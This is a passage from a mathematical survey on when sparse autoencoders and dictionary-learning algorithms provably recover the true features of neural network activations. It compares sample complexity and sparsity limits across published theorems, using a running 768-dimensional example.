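The activation can reproduce the true probabilities exactly, so the optimal network does, and the argument with ratios of probabilities applies. The extra term $\nu(z)$ is the part of the activation that the readout $U$ ignores. It can be any nonlinear function, and it vanishes only if the readout uses all $n$ dimensions. An SAE trained on the whole activation would have to fit this term too.

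If the network has too few dimensions ($n < r$), the optimal network is generically nonlinear. Any linear map then sends some relevant direction in the space of variables to zero, so moving the variables in that direction changes the true probabilities but not the predictions. Zhou and Klindt prove that a linear network could be optimal only if it gave every label the same probability on every input, and that another linear network would do better than that one. In their simulation with $r = 8$, a nonlinear encoder predicted better than a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at 8 and 10.

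However, the proof assumes that the variables fill a region of space with positive density. Variables with at most $k$ nonzero entries lie in a union of $k$-dimensional subspaces, so the proof doesn't cover them. If 4,096 sparse features each had a separate effect on the next token, $r$ would be well above 768, and we couldn't determine from either result whether the optimal 768-dimensional activations were linear in the features. This is the situation people usually mean by superposition.

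**Sparse recovery.** In the discriminative setting, suppose that $n \ge r$, every $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries, and $A^*$ has spark greater than $2k$. Zhou and Klindt show that $A = BA^*$ for an injective matrix $B$. Therefore $A$ has the same spark as $A^*$, so $z$ is the only $k$-sparse code for $Az$.

This theorem assumes that $A$ is known. Zhou and Klindt present it as explaining why dictionary learning recovers the variables, but dictionary learning also has to find $A$ from the activations. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers that step, because $A$ meets the spark condition, but only if there are enough activations from every support. For the running example, that was about $10^{98}$ activations.

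The condition $n \ge r$ also changes what superposition means. In the running example, the next token would have to depend on the 4,096 variables only through 768 combinations of them, so the compression would be a property of language that the network reproduces. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, by contrast, each feature mattered separately, and the network compressed the features into fewer dimensions to save space. If $r$ were at most 768, widening a model's last layer would not improve its best possible predictions.

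Zhou and Klindt tested recovery with 16 variables, $n = r = 8$ and up to $k = 3$ active variables. They made the encoder linear, so this experiment doesn't test whether networks come to represent variables linearly. When they knew $A$, an L1 method recovered the variables almost perfectly, whereas the best linear readout explained only about half of their variance. When they also had to learn the dictionary, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was about 0.86 at $k = 1$ and lower at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. The dictionary is unique at $k = 1$ without noise, so the imperfect recovery there comes from the learning algorithm.

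In the generative setting with $n = m$, Zhou and Klindt also prove that each neuron encodes exactly one variable if activations can't be negative, their variance within classes is fixed, and the network minimises their average squared size. With non-negative weights, a neuron that responds to two variables adds a positive cross term to that average, so no neuron does this at the minimum. In simulations with five variables, 3 of 10 runs came close to this solution within a million training steps without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and all 10 did with it. With weight decay, networks whose outputs could be negative did almost as well, so non-negativity may matter less in practice than in the proof.

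**Real activations.** Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if neurons capture true variables, the most interpretable neurons in one network should have close counterparts in others. They scored neurons in four image models for interpretability and compared each score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. The relationship was positive for all 12 ordered pairs. It was weaker in three language models, which were given single words without context. For the visual cortices of two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 ($p = 0.099$) and 0.135 ($p = 0.31$), neither significant at the 5% level. Zhou and Klindt did not test whether activations are linear in any variable with these comparisons. Interpretable neurons might have counterparts simply because they respond to common, conspicuous properties of the input.

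### When the log odds are linear

All the results on true variables depend on the log-linear relation $p(y \mid z) = \text{softmax}(Wz)$. It means that a variable shifts the log odds between two tokens by the same amount whatever the other variables are. We can partly test how much this matters by comparing the simulations in which Reizinger and colleagues and Zhou and Klindt changed the distribution of the variables within each class:

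| Simulation | Distribution within a class | Log odds linear in $z$? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reizinger and colleagues | Normal on a sphere | Yes | 99.8% of variance |
| | Normal, equal variances | Yes | 99.6% of variance |
| | Laplace | No | 85.4% of variance |
| Zhou and Klindt | Exponential | Yes | 0.994 correlation |
| | Gamma | Yes, if the classes share a shape | 0.990 correlation |
| | Weibull | No, but linear in a power of $z$ | 0.984 correlation |
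| | Log-normal | No, but linear in $\log z$ | 0.668 correlation |

Except in the Weibull case, recovery is nearly perfect when the log odds are linear and clearly worse when they are not. The correlations measure whether single neurons match single variables, which is a stricter test than measuring how much variance a linear map explains.

Language easily breaks the relation. Suppose that one variable records whether a reviewer liked a film, and another whether the last word was "not". The log odds of "good" over "bad" might be:

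| | After "The film was" | After "The film was not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer liked it | +2 | −2 |
| Reviewer disliked it | −2 | +2 |

Liking the film raises the log odds by 4 in one column and lowers them by 4 in the other, and no weighted sum of the two variables can do both. Adding a third variable, "a favourable word comes next", fixes this. For any model of this form, the last-layer activations satisfy the relation if we use them as the variables, so the open question is whether *sparse and meaningful* variables also satisfy it. Variables close to the choice of the next word may, but variables that interact in determining that choice, like the two in this example, do not. Zhou and Klindt did not test the relation on real data, and they name the existence of a true sparse process as the largest gap in their account.

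### Middle layers

Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, but the proofs apply only to the last layer, where the activations feed directly into a softmax. A middle layer passes its activations to further nonlinear layers, which can undo a nonlinear code. For example, a middle layer could store $(z_1,\ z_2 + z_1^2)$ instead of $(z_1, z_2)$, and a later layer could subtract $z_1^2$ to recover $z_2$, so the predictions would be the same. As $z_1$ varies with $z_2$ fixed, the activation moves along a parabola, so no dictionary with $z_1$ and $z_2$ as its codes can reproduce it. A later section covers evidence of curved features in real models.

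Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much closer to being linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. That fits the theory, but the earlier layers may also differ because models of different sizes compute different things there.

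Two features of transformers still give reason to expect some linearity in middle layers. Each later block begins by multiplying the activations by matrices, so a variable stored along a direction is easy to use. Each block's output is also added to its input, so part of a middle layer's activation reaches the last layer unchanged. These features encourage linear representations during training, but nobody has used them to prove that an optimal network must represent its variables linearly in middle layers.

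## Algorithms that provably find an overcomplete dictionary

Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees that enough sparse activations determine the dictionary, but doesn't give a way to find it. The direct approach is to look for the $D$ and $Z$ that satisfy $DZ = X$ with the fewest nonzero coefficients in $Z$. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proved that this is NP-hard, even if there are only as many atoms as dimensions.

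The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, that of finding, for a given matrix $M$ with more columns than rows, the invertible matrix $B$ for which $BM$ has the fewest nonzero entries. If $X = M$, $m = n$ and $M$ has full rank, any dictionary that reproduces $M$ must be invertible, so $Z = D^{-1}M$ and finding the sparsest codes is the same as finding the best $B$. Tillmann also showed, under a slightly stronger complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the fewest nonzero coefficients. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives a second proof of NP-hardness.

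These results are about the worst case, and a matrix that encodes a hard problem may look nothing like activations generated from a fixed dictionary and random sparse codes. Algorithms with guarantees therefore assume that activations are generated this way, usually with atoms that barely overlap, coefficients that are not too small, and supports that are close to random. With these assumptions, most of the algorithms below need $10^8$ activations or fewer in the running example, ignoring constants, compared with about $10^{98}$ for Hillar and Sommer's theorem. However, the algorithms' limits on $k$ are much harder to meet.

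### Sparse vectors in the row space

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers the dictionary. It works only for square dictionaries, with $m = n$ independent atoms. Each row of $Z$ lists one feature's coefficients over all the activations, and since $Z = D^{-1}X$, each row is a linear combination of the rows of $X$. The algorithm looks for the sparsest nonzero combinations.

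The two-atom example from the first section shows how this works. Its four activations give

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 0.6 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting 0.75 times the second row from the first gives $(2, 3, 0, 0)$, the coefficients of the first feature. Multiplying the second row by 1.25 gives $(0, 0, 1, 2)$, the coefficients of the second.

With more rows, we can't try every combination. Spielman and colleagues instead pick one activation $r$ and solve a linear program:

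$$\text{minimise } \|w^\top X\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r^\top w = 1 .$$

Let $u = D^\top w$ and let $b$ be the code of $r$. The problem becomes minimising $\|u^\top Z\|_1$ subject to $b^\top u = 1$. If all the rows of $Z$ have similar sums of absolute values, the minimiser $u$ puts all its weight on the position of the largest entry of $b$. Then $u^\top Z$ is a multiple of the row of $Z$ for the feature that is strongest in $r$. In the example, $r = (2, 0)$ gives $(1, 1.5, 0, 0)$, half of the first feature's row. The algorithm repeats this for every activation and keeps the $n$ sparsest independent results. If the strongest coefficients in $r$ are tied, it can use the sum of two activations instead. When their supports share a single atom, that atom often has the largest coefficient in the sum.

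The algorithm succeeds with high probability if $k$ is at most about $\sqrt n$ and the number of activations $N$ is at least about $n^2 \log^2 n$. The dictionary is unique under much weaker conditions, with $N$ proportional to $n \log n$ and $k$ up to a constant fraction of $n$, so the $\sqrt n$ limit comes from the method, not the data.

To see where this limit comes from, suppose a solution spreads its weight over all $k$ atoms in $r$, giving each a weight of about $1/k$. Another activation shares about $k^2/n$ of these atoms. If the signs are random, their sum is about $\sqrt{k^2/n}$, and multiplying by the weight $1/k$ gives an average objective of about $1/\sqrt n$ per activation. Putting all the weight on one atom gives about $k/n$, which is larger once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt n$. Spielman and colleagues prove that the version with a single activation fails when $k$ is larger than a constant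 times $\sqrt{n \log n}$. For $n = 768$, $\sqrt n$ is about 28, but this is not an exact threshold. With 768 atoms, $k = 40$ and Gaussian coefficients, I estimate that the single atom still gives a lower average objective, about 0.017 against 0.033.

The proof assumes that each feature is active independently of the others. Any two rows of $Z$ then have mostly different nonzero positions, so combining them gives a denser row. But if feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, adding a multiple of the first row to the second makes it no denser. This is the same ambiguity as in the five-atom example with the missing pair.

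The method also fails for overcomplete dictionaries. Isolating one feature requires a vector $w$ perpendicular to every other atom, and no such $w$ exists if the other atoms span the whole space, as they normally do in the running example.

### Clustering activations that share an atom

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, begin by testing whether two activations share an atom. If $x$ has support $S$ and $x'$ has support $S'$, their inner product is

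$$\langle x, x' \rangle = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S'} z_i z'_j \langle d_i, d_j \rangle .$$

Suppose every nonzero coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$. In the inner product of two activations, each shared atom contributes $+1$ or $-1$, and every other term is at most $\mu$ in size. If the activations share no atom, the inner product is therefore at most $k^2\mu$ in size. When this bound is below 1/2, any two activations whose inner product is at least 1/2 in size must share an atom. Since $\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt n$ at best, this allows $k$ up to about $n^{1/4}$. If the signs are random, most of the other terms cancel and leave a sum of about $k\mu$, which raises the limit to about $\sqrt n / \log n$.

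In the running example, the test doesn't work. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.036. At $k = 40$, the sum of the unwanted terms has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hides a shared atom's contribution of 1. The standard deviation would be at most a third of the threshold only if $k$ were 4 or less.

When the test does work, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

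1. Link every two activations whose inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.
2. Choose two linked activations, $u$ and $v$. For every other activation $w$, count the activations that have links to all three.
3. Put $w$ in a cluster with $u$ and $v$ if the count is high. If the three share an atom, a random activation has links to all of them with probability at least $k/2m$, because it may use the same atom. Otherwise it must usually share a different atom with each one, which has a probability of at most about $k^6/m^3$.
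4. Repeat for many pairs, and discard any cluster whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller one. A pair that shares exactly one atom gives the cluster of all the activations that use it, while a pair that shares two atoms gives a larger cluster.
5. Within each cluster, select the activations in which the shared atom has the same sign, and average them. The other atoms have random signs and cancel, leaving the shared atom.

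The two probabilities in the third step are far enough apart only if $k$ is below about $m^{2/5}$, which is 28 for 4,096 atoms. At $k = 40$, the bounds are 0.005 for activations that share an atom and 0.06 for those that don't, so we can't provably distinguish the two cases by the count. Comparing larger groups of activations raises the limit on $k$ to almost $\sqrt m = 64$, but it requires more data and doesn't help with the inner products in the first step.

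The proof allows supports that aren't completely random, as long as any three atoms occur together at most a constant factor more often than by chance. If two features always occur together in the running example, they do so about 100 times more often than by chance. Their atoms then have the same cluster, and the algorithm can't separate them.

Arora and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows triples to occur together more often, by a factor that can grow almost as fast as $n^{1/4}$. It doesn't require random signs either, so it also covers positive coefficients. But $k$ can be at most about $n^{1/4}$ (5) and at most about $m^{1/4}$ (8), and more data does not reduce the error in the estimated atoms to zero.

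Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently developed a similar method. They take two linked activations, collect all the activations linked to both, and check whether most pairs in this set are also linked. If so, the two activations probably share exactly one atom, and the direction in which the set varies most is close to that atom.

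The number of activations this method needs grows only slightly faster than $m$, but the method assumes that all supports of size $k$ are equally likely. Under this assumption, an activation linked to two others that share one atom also uses that atom with probability at least $1 - k^3/m$. At $k = 40$ and $m = 4{,}096$, this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem requires $k^3$ to be below $m/1536$, so with 4,096 atoms it allows only one to be active. Allowing 40 would require about 98 million atoms.

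### Alternating minimisation from a good start

In practice, researchers usually learn dictionaries by alternating between codes and atoms. Finding both together is a difficult non-convex problem, but, as *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017) notes, each step on its own is convex, so standard methods can solve it. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analysed this version:

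1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a code for each activation by L1 minimisation.
2. Set the small coefficients to zero, so that the remaining ones all belong to true atoms.
3. Hold the codes fixed, find the dictionary that best reproduces the activations by least squares, and rescale its atoms to unit length.

Suppose every atom in the current dictionary is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The coefficients are then wrong by at most $9k\epsilon$. When least squares re-estimates an atom, errors in the other atoms' coefficients can distort the estimate. But if supports are uniformly random, any given other atom is present in only about 1% of the activations that contain the atom being estimated. The distortion is therefore small, and the new error is at most a constant times $(k^3/\sqrt n)\,\epsilon$. If $k$ is small enough compared with $n^{1/6}$, the error bound at least halves in every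 round. This argument fails if two atoms always occur together, because errors in one atom's coefficients can then affect every activation used to estimate the other.

The theorem requires a starting dictionary whose atoms are all within $1/(2592k^2)$ of the true ones, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ at $k = 40$. The constant in front of $k^3/\sqrt n$ is at least 25,050, so the proof requires more than two billion dimensions even with one active atom.

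Alternating minimisation worked much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. With 200 atoms in 100 dimensions and three active at a time, Agarwal and colleagues used their earlier clustering method to find a starting dictionary with an error of 0.56, on a scale where a random direction scores nearly 1. Alternating minimisation reduced the error to $10^{-6}$, although the theorem would have required a start about 10,000 times more accurate. The experiments also suggested that a number of activations proportional to $m$ is enough, whereas the theorem requires about $m^2 \log m$. But the experiments used uniformly random supports, so they don't test whether the method tolerates correlated features.

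Starting points also matter in practice. In simulations, Spielman and colleagues ran two popular alternating methods, K-SVD and online dictionary learning, from five random starts each. Both sometimes ended at a wrong dictionary, even on fairly sparse problems. An SAE replaces the first two steps with an encoder, and the next section covers what researchers have proved about it.

### Fourth moments and tensor decomposition

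Inner products compare two activations at a time. Averages over many activations can reveal atoms even when those comparisons fail. Suppose that all supports are equally likely and that each nonzero coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. For a unit vector $u$, let $a_i = \langle d_i, u\rangle$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle x, u\rangle^4 = \frac{k}{m}\sum_i a_i^4 + \frac{3k(k-1)}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} a_i^2 a_j^2 .$$

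If the atoms are evenly spread, the second term is nearly the same in every direction. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the first sum is at least 1 when $u$ is an atom but only about 0.02 in a typical direction. At $k = 40$, the fourth moment is about 0.018 along an atom and 0.008 in a typical direction. So the atoms can still be identified from the data, even though comparing pairs of activations doesn't identify them.

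These peaks are hard to find among all the directions in 768 dimensions. We can collect the fourth moments in a four-dimensional array, or tensor, with $768^4 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{11}$ entries. The first sum in the formula corresponds to a sum of $m$ simple tensors, one for each atom, and we can try to recover these tensors by tensor decomposition.

The sum-of-squares method relaxes this search. It looks for a list of numbers that could be the averages of products of $u$'s entries, rather than for $u$ itself. It requires the average of every squared polynomial, up to a chosen degree, to be non-negative. The resulting problem is convex, and raising the degree makes it more accurate but much larger. Arora and colleagues report that this approach, due to Barak, Kelner and Steurer, finds an approximate dictionary even when $k$ is almost proportional to $n$, and under weaker assumptions than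 Arora and colleagues make. However, the running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like $m^{\log m}$. For 4,096 atoms, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, ignoring constants. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) also addresses values of $k$ far above $\sqrt n$.

The formula for the fourth moment resembles the fourth-order cumulant in ICA, but it requires only that features have random signs and that pairs of features occur together about equally often. Arora and colleagues note that algorithms for overcomplete ICA require any four features to be active independently of each other.

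Without that second condition, the fourth moment may not be largest along the atoms. Suppose two perpendicular unit-length atoms, $d_1$ and $d_2$, always occur together, with independent random signs. When they are active, the fourth moment along either atom is 1. Along the direction halfway between them, the projection is $\pm\sqrt 2$ half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the fourth moment is 2. A method that looks for the largest fourth moment would return $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt 2$ as an atom.

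### The true dictionary as a local minimum

Another line of work studies whether the true dictionary is at least a local minimum of the objective, meaning that no small change to the dictionary lowers the objective. One such objective is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, subject to exact reconstruction with unit-length atoms. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, and we tilt $d_1$ towards $d_2$ by a small angle $\alpha$. To reproduce the same activation, the second coefficient must change from $z_2$ to about $z_2 - \alpha z_1$, while the first hardly changes.

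On activations that use only the first atom, the second coefficient was zero before the tilt, so the tilt increases the sum by $\alpha|z_1|$. On activations that use both atoms, the tilt increases or decreases the sum by the same amount, depending on the signs. With random signs, these changes average out, so the tilt increases the total as long as feature 1 sometimes occurs without feature 2.

If the true coefficients are all positive, the changes no longer cancel, and the sum decreases by $\alpha z_1$ whenever both features are active. If the coefficients of feature 1 also have equal size and feature 2 is present in more than half of the activations that contain feature 1, the tilt lowers the total, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. Unlike a ReLU SAE, this objective allows the new codes to be negative.

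Agarwal and colleagues summarise the main results in their paper on alternating minimisation. Gribonval and Schnass proved that the true dictionary is a local minimum when it is square and the data have no noise. Geng, Wang and Wright extended this to overcomplete dictionaries with low coherence and $k$ up to about $\sqrt n$. For dictionaries with evenly spread atoms, their result needs about $m^5k/n^2$ activations, or $8 \times 10^{13}$ in the running example. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach allowed noise and showed that there is a local minimum near the true dictionary. Their result needs about $m^4k^2$ activations, or $4 \times 10^{17}$.

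A local minimum is useful only to an algorithm that starts close enough to it, and these results don't provide a way to find such a starting point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions of this kind without assuming how the data arose, and a later section covers that paper.

### How the guarantees compare

The table omits constants. The numbers in brackets are for $n = 768$, $m = 4{,}096$ and $k = 40$, except in the first row, where $m = 768$. "Low coherence" means that $\mu$ is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$.

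| Method | Limit on $k$ | Dictionary | Activations | Noise | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row space (Spielman and colleagues) | $\sqrt n$ (28) | Square, invertible | $n^2\log^2 n$ ($3 \times 10^7$) | None | Each atom active independently |
| Clustering (Arora and colleagues) | $\sqrt n/\log n$ (4) and $m^{2/5}$ (28) | Overcomplete, low coherence | $(m^2/k^2 + mk^2)\log m$ ($5 \times 10^7$) | Gaussian | Triples at most a constant times chance |
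| Clustering, weaker assumptions (Arora and colleagues) | $n^{1/4}$ (5) and $m^{1/4}$ (8) | Overcomplete, low coherence | $mn^{3/2}\log m\log n/k^2$ ($3 \times 10^6$) | Gaussian | Triples up to nearly $n^{1/4}$ times chance |
| Clustering (Agarwal and colleagues) | $n^{1/4}$ (5) and $m^{1/4}$ (8) | Overcomplete, low coherence | $m \log m$ ($3 \times 10^4$) | None | Uniformly random |
| Alternating minimisation (Agarwal and colleagues) | $n^{1/6}$ (3) | Overcomplete, restricted isometry, good start | $m^2\log m$ ($10^8$) | None | Uniformly random |
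| Local minimum (Geng and colleagues) | $\sqrt n$ (28) | Overcomplete, low coherence | $m^5k/n^2$ ($8 \times 10^{13}$) | None | Random model |

Every method except the local-minimum result needs fewer activations than the $5 \times 10^8$ tokens in the training set discussed earlier. The limits on $k$ are the main obstacle, since none reaches 40 even if we ignore the constants. The clustering guarantees that allow noise assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the codes, as the ICA result does.

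The assumptions about supports are harder to relax than the limits on $k$. Better algorithms may allow larger values of $k$, and the experiments with alternating minimisation suggest that the constants are pessimistic. But features in language are related to each other, and clustering, least squares and fourth moments all fail, for different reasons, in the example where two atoms always occur together.

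### Querying a function instead of sampling activations

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, avoids assumptions about supports by changing the problem. Instead of a fixed set of activations, the researcher has a function and can evaluate it at any chosen point. The function is a sum of responses to different directions,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i(v_i^\top x) ,$$

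where each $v_i$ is an unknown unit vector, each $\sigma_i$ is an unknown function of one variable, and $m$ may be larger than the dimension of $x$. For example, $f$ could be a network with one hidden layer.

The method uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a sum of waves. A function that varies only along $v_i$ consists only of waves that travel along $v_i$. The transform of $f$ is therefore concentrated on $m$ lines through the origin, one for each feature. The algorithm estimates how much of the transform lies in a large region, discards the region if that amount is close to zero, and otherwise divides the region and repeats the test on each part. This finds the lines without searching the whole space.

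Liu proves that a polynomial number of queries is enough to recover every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to sign and a small error. The result requires that no two directions are nearly parallel, that the responses are Lipschitz (they change no faster than a fixed rate), and that the queried function is very close to $f$ everywhere. It does not require any condition on sparsity or on which features occur together.

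Linear responses don't work, because the sum of several linear functions is a single linear function, which has only one direction. The limit on the rate of change also matters because it excludes functions like $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, whose slope grows without bound. This function is a sum of two nonlinear responses, but rotating the two directions gives the same function, so the directions can't be identified.

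Liu's directions are the ones that a later computation uses, which are not necessarily the atoms of the activations. For example, if a function responds only to the sum of two features' coefficients, querying it would reveal one direction even though the activations contain two atoms. Applying Liu's result to a language model would also require the rest of the network to be almost exactly a sum of functions that each respond to one direction, which the paper assumes but does not test.

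## What sparse autoencoders are proven to recover

The algorithms in the previous section can search for each code, but an SAE has to compute it in a single pass, so the earlier guarantees don't automatically apply to SAEs. Theorems about SAEs address whether the true features minimise the training loss, whether anything else also does, and whether training finds the true features.

### One step instead of a search

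The amortisation gap is how much worse an encoder's codes are than the best sparse codes for the same activations. It is zero only if the encoder's architecture can produce the best codes and training finds the right weights (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the usual SAE encoder cannot always produce the best codes when the dictionary is overcomplete and two or more atoms can be active at once.

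The four atoms from the section on known directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ along the coordinate axes and $d_4 = (1,1,1)$, show why. Their non-negative codes with at most two active atoms are unique, and trying the six pairs of atoms finds them. An encoder would have to give the fourth latent these values:

| Activation | Code | Correct value of latent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | $d_1$ | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | $d_4$ | 1 |
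| (2, 1, 1) | $d_4 + d_1$ | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1) | $d_4 + d_2$ | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | $d_4 + d_3$ | 1 |

The latent computes $w^\top x + c$ for some weights $w$ and constant $c$, and a threshold then either keeps the result or replaces it with zero. The result must be 1 for both $(1,1,1)$ and $(2,1,1)$, so the first entry of $w$ is 0. The last two rows show that the other entries are 0 too. The latent therefore computes 1 for every activation, including $(1,0,0)$, where it should be off. TopK doesn't help, because by the same argument the other three latents also always equal 1, so TopK can't tell which of the four should be on.

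The general proof uses the same idea. If adding a second atom must not change the first atom's latent, then $w_i^\top d_j$ must be 0 for $j \neq i$ and 1 for $j = i$. So $WD$ is the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $W$ has only $n$ columns, so $WD$ has rank at most $n$.

When only one atom is active, the argument fails and the gap can be zero. If the atoms have unit length and $W = D^\top$, the true atom has the largest inner product with the activation, and that inner product equals the atom's coefficient. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ therefore returns the exact code.

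O'Neill and colleagues stress that their theorem is about recovering every sparse code exactly. An encoder can still be nearly right on most activations. In the running example with random directions, 40 coefficients equal to 1, no error and $W = D^\top$, each latent computes its true coefficient plus interference with a standard deviation of about 0.23. TopK would select about 36 of the 40 correct atoms, even though the sparsest code is unique.

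Uniqueness theorems for known directions therefore don't establish what an SAE returns. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that decoders of a certain sparse design have unique $k$-sparse codes, but the proof assumes ideal decoding, not a trained encoder. A better encoder isn't always enough either, because Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, another one reconstructs equally well with different codes.

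O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with two other methods of computing codes, using artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes that correlated nearly 10% better with the true codes than the SAE's did, and optimising each code separately worked best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the SAE's atoms were about 10% worse than those of the other two methods, so a weak encoder can harm the atoms as well as the codes.

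O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 activations. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower normalised reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to interpret. One language model described each latent, and a second used the description to predict when the latent would fire. The median score for these predictions was 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. A later section on independently trained dictionaries covers encoders that take several steps.

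### The true features as an optimum

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask which encoder minimises the reconstruction loss when the activations have the form $x = Dz$. They assume that each feature is active independently with the same probability. Their SAE has no offset or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They prove that the encoder $W = D^\top$ minimises the loss if the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models.

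An SAE with these weights has the true atoms but not the true codes, because its latents compute $\sigma(D^\top D z)$, where $\sigma$ is the threshold function. Cui and colleagues give two examples. The last column adds the sparsest non-negative code that reproduces each activation exactly.

| Atoms | True code | Activation | SAE's code | Sparsest exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
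| Three at 120° to each other | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.17, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

In the first example, the strongest feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, and the weakest now looks like the strongest. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. In the second, two of the three features disappear, which they call feature vanishing.

In the first example, the second and third atoms are opposites, so the activation contains only the difference between their coefficients, and no encoder could recover the true code. The SAE returns the sparsest code. In the second example, overlap between the atoms accounts for the difference between $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, and the amortisation gap accounts for the rest of the error.

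The training loss doesn't reveal such errors. Let $e$ be the difference between the true code and the SAE's code. For $W = D^\top$, the reconstruction loss minus the squared error of the code is

$$e^\top (D^\top D - I)\, e .$$

In the first example, $e = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$, so the squared error of the code is 1.28. This expression is −1.28, so the reconstruction loss is zero.

Cui and colleagues propose to reduce this mismatch by weighting the error in each coordinate of the activation, with smaller weights where more features overlap. They report that latents trained this way were more interpretable. But weighting can't restore lost information. The SAE in the first example has zero loss with any weights. The weights also depend on the coordinate axes, which have no special meaning in many layers.

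The errors disappear if features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Cui and colleagues prove that $W = D^\top$ then recovers the exact codes for any atoms whose pairwise inner products are zero or negative. When only feature $i$ is active, the pre-activation of every other latent $j$ is $z_i \langle d_j, d_i\rangle \le 0$, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

Neither condition holds in the running example. Each feature is inactive on 99% of inputs, but 40 are active at a time. Co-occurrence would be rare only if each feature were active on far less than one input in 4,096. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less, so 768 dimensions allow 1,536 atoms, fewer than the example's 4,096 features.

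Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow positive inner products and separate encoder and decoder weights. Their analysis also covers transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. They replace the loss with a sum over features, each active alone:

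$$\tilde L = \sum_{i} M_i\, \| d_i - D'\sigma(W d_i)\|^2 .$$

Here $D'$ is the learned decoder, and $M_i$ combines how often feature $i$ occurs alone with how strong it is. They prove that using the true atoms for both $W$ and $D'$ gives a loss of at most $m^2M^2\sum_i M_i$, where $M$ is the largest inner product between two atoms.

The bound is small only if $M$ is far below $1/m$. An SAE that always outputs zero has a loss of $\sum_i M_i$. With 4,096 random directions, a ReLU SAE built from the true atoms would have a higher loss than this, because about half of the other latents would fire weakly for each feature and together add about 2.7 times the atom to the reconstruction. Suitable thresholds or a small $k$ in TopK would prevent this, but Tang and colleagues leave out offsets to simplify the analysis.

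### Other optima

An SAE can also reach low loss with a dictionary unrelated to the true one. Suppose the true atoms are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and a ReLU SAE has the same atoms rotated by 45 degrees. Each pair of opposite latents reproduces the activation's component along their line, one when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The SAE therefore reconstructs every activation exactly but recovers none of the true atoms. In 768 dimensions, 1,536 latents are enough to reconstruct any data exactly in this way.

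Tang and colleagues found the same problem with four known features, where an SAE reached almost zero loss with directions that matched none of the true ones. They prove that $\tilde L$ is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each atom in isolation. This condition has many solutions if there are more latents than features.

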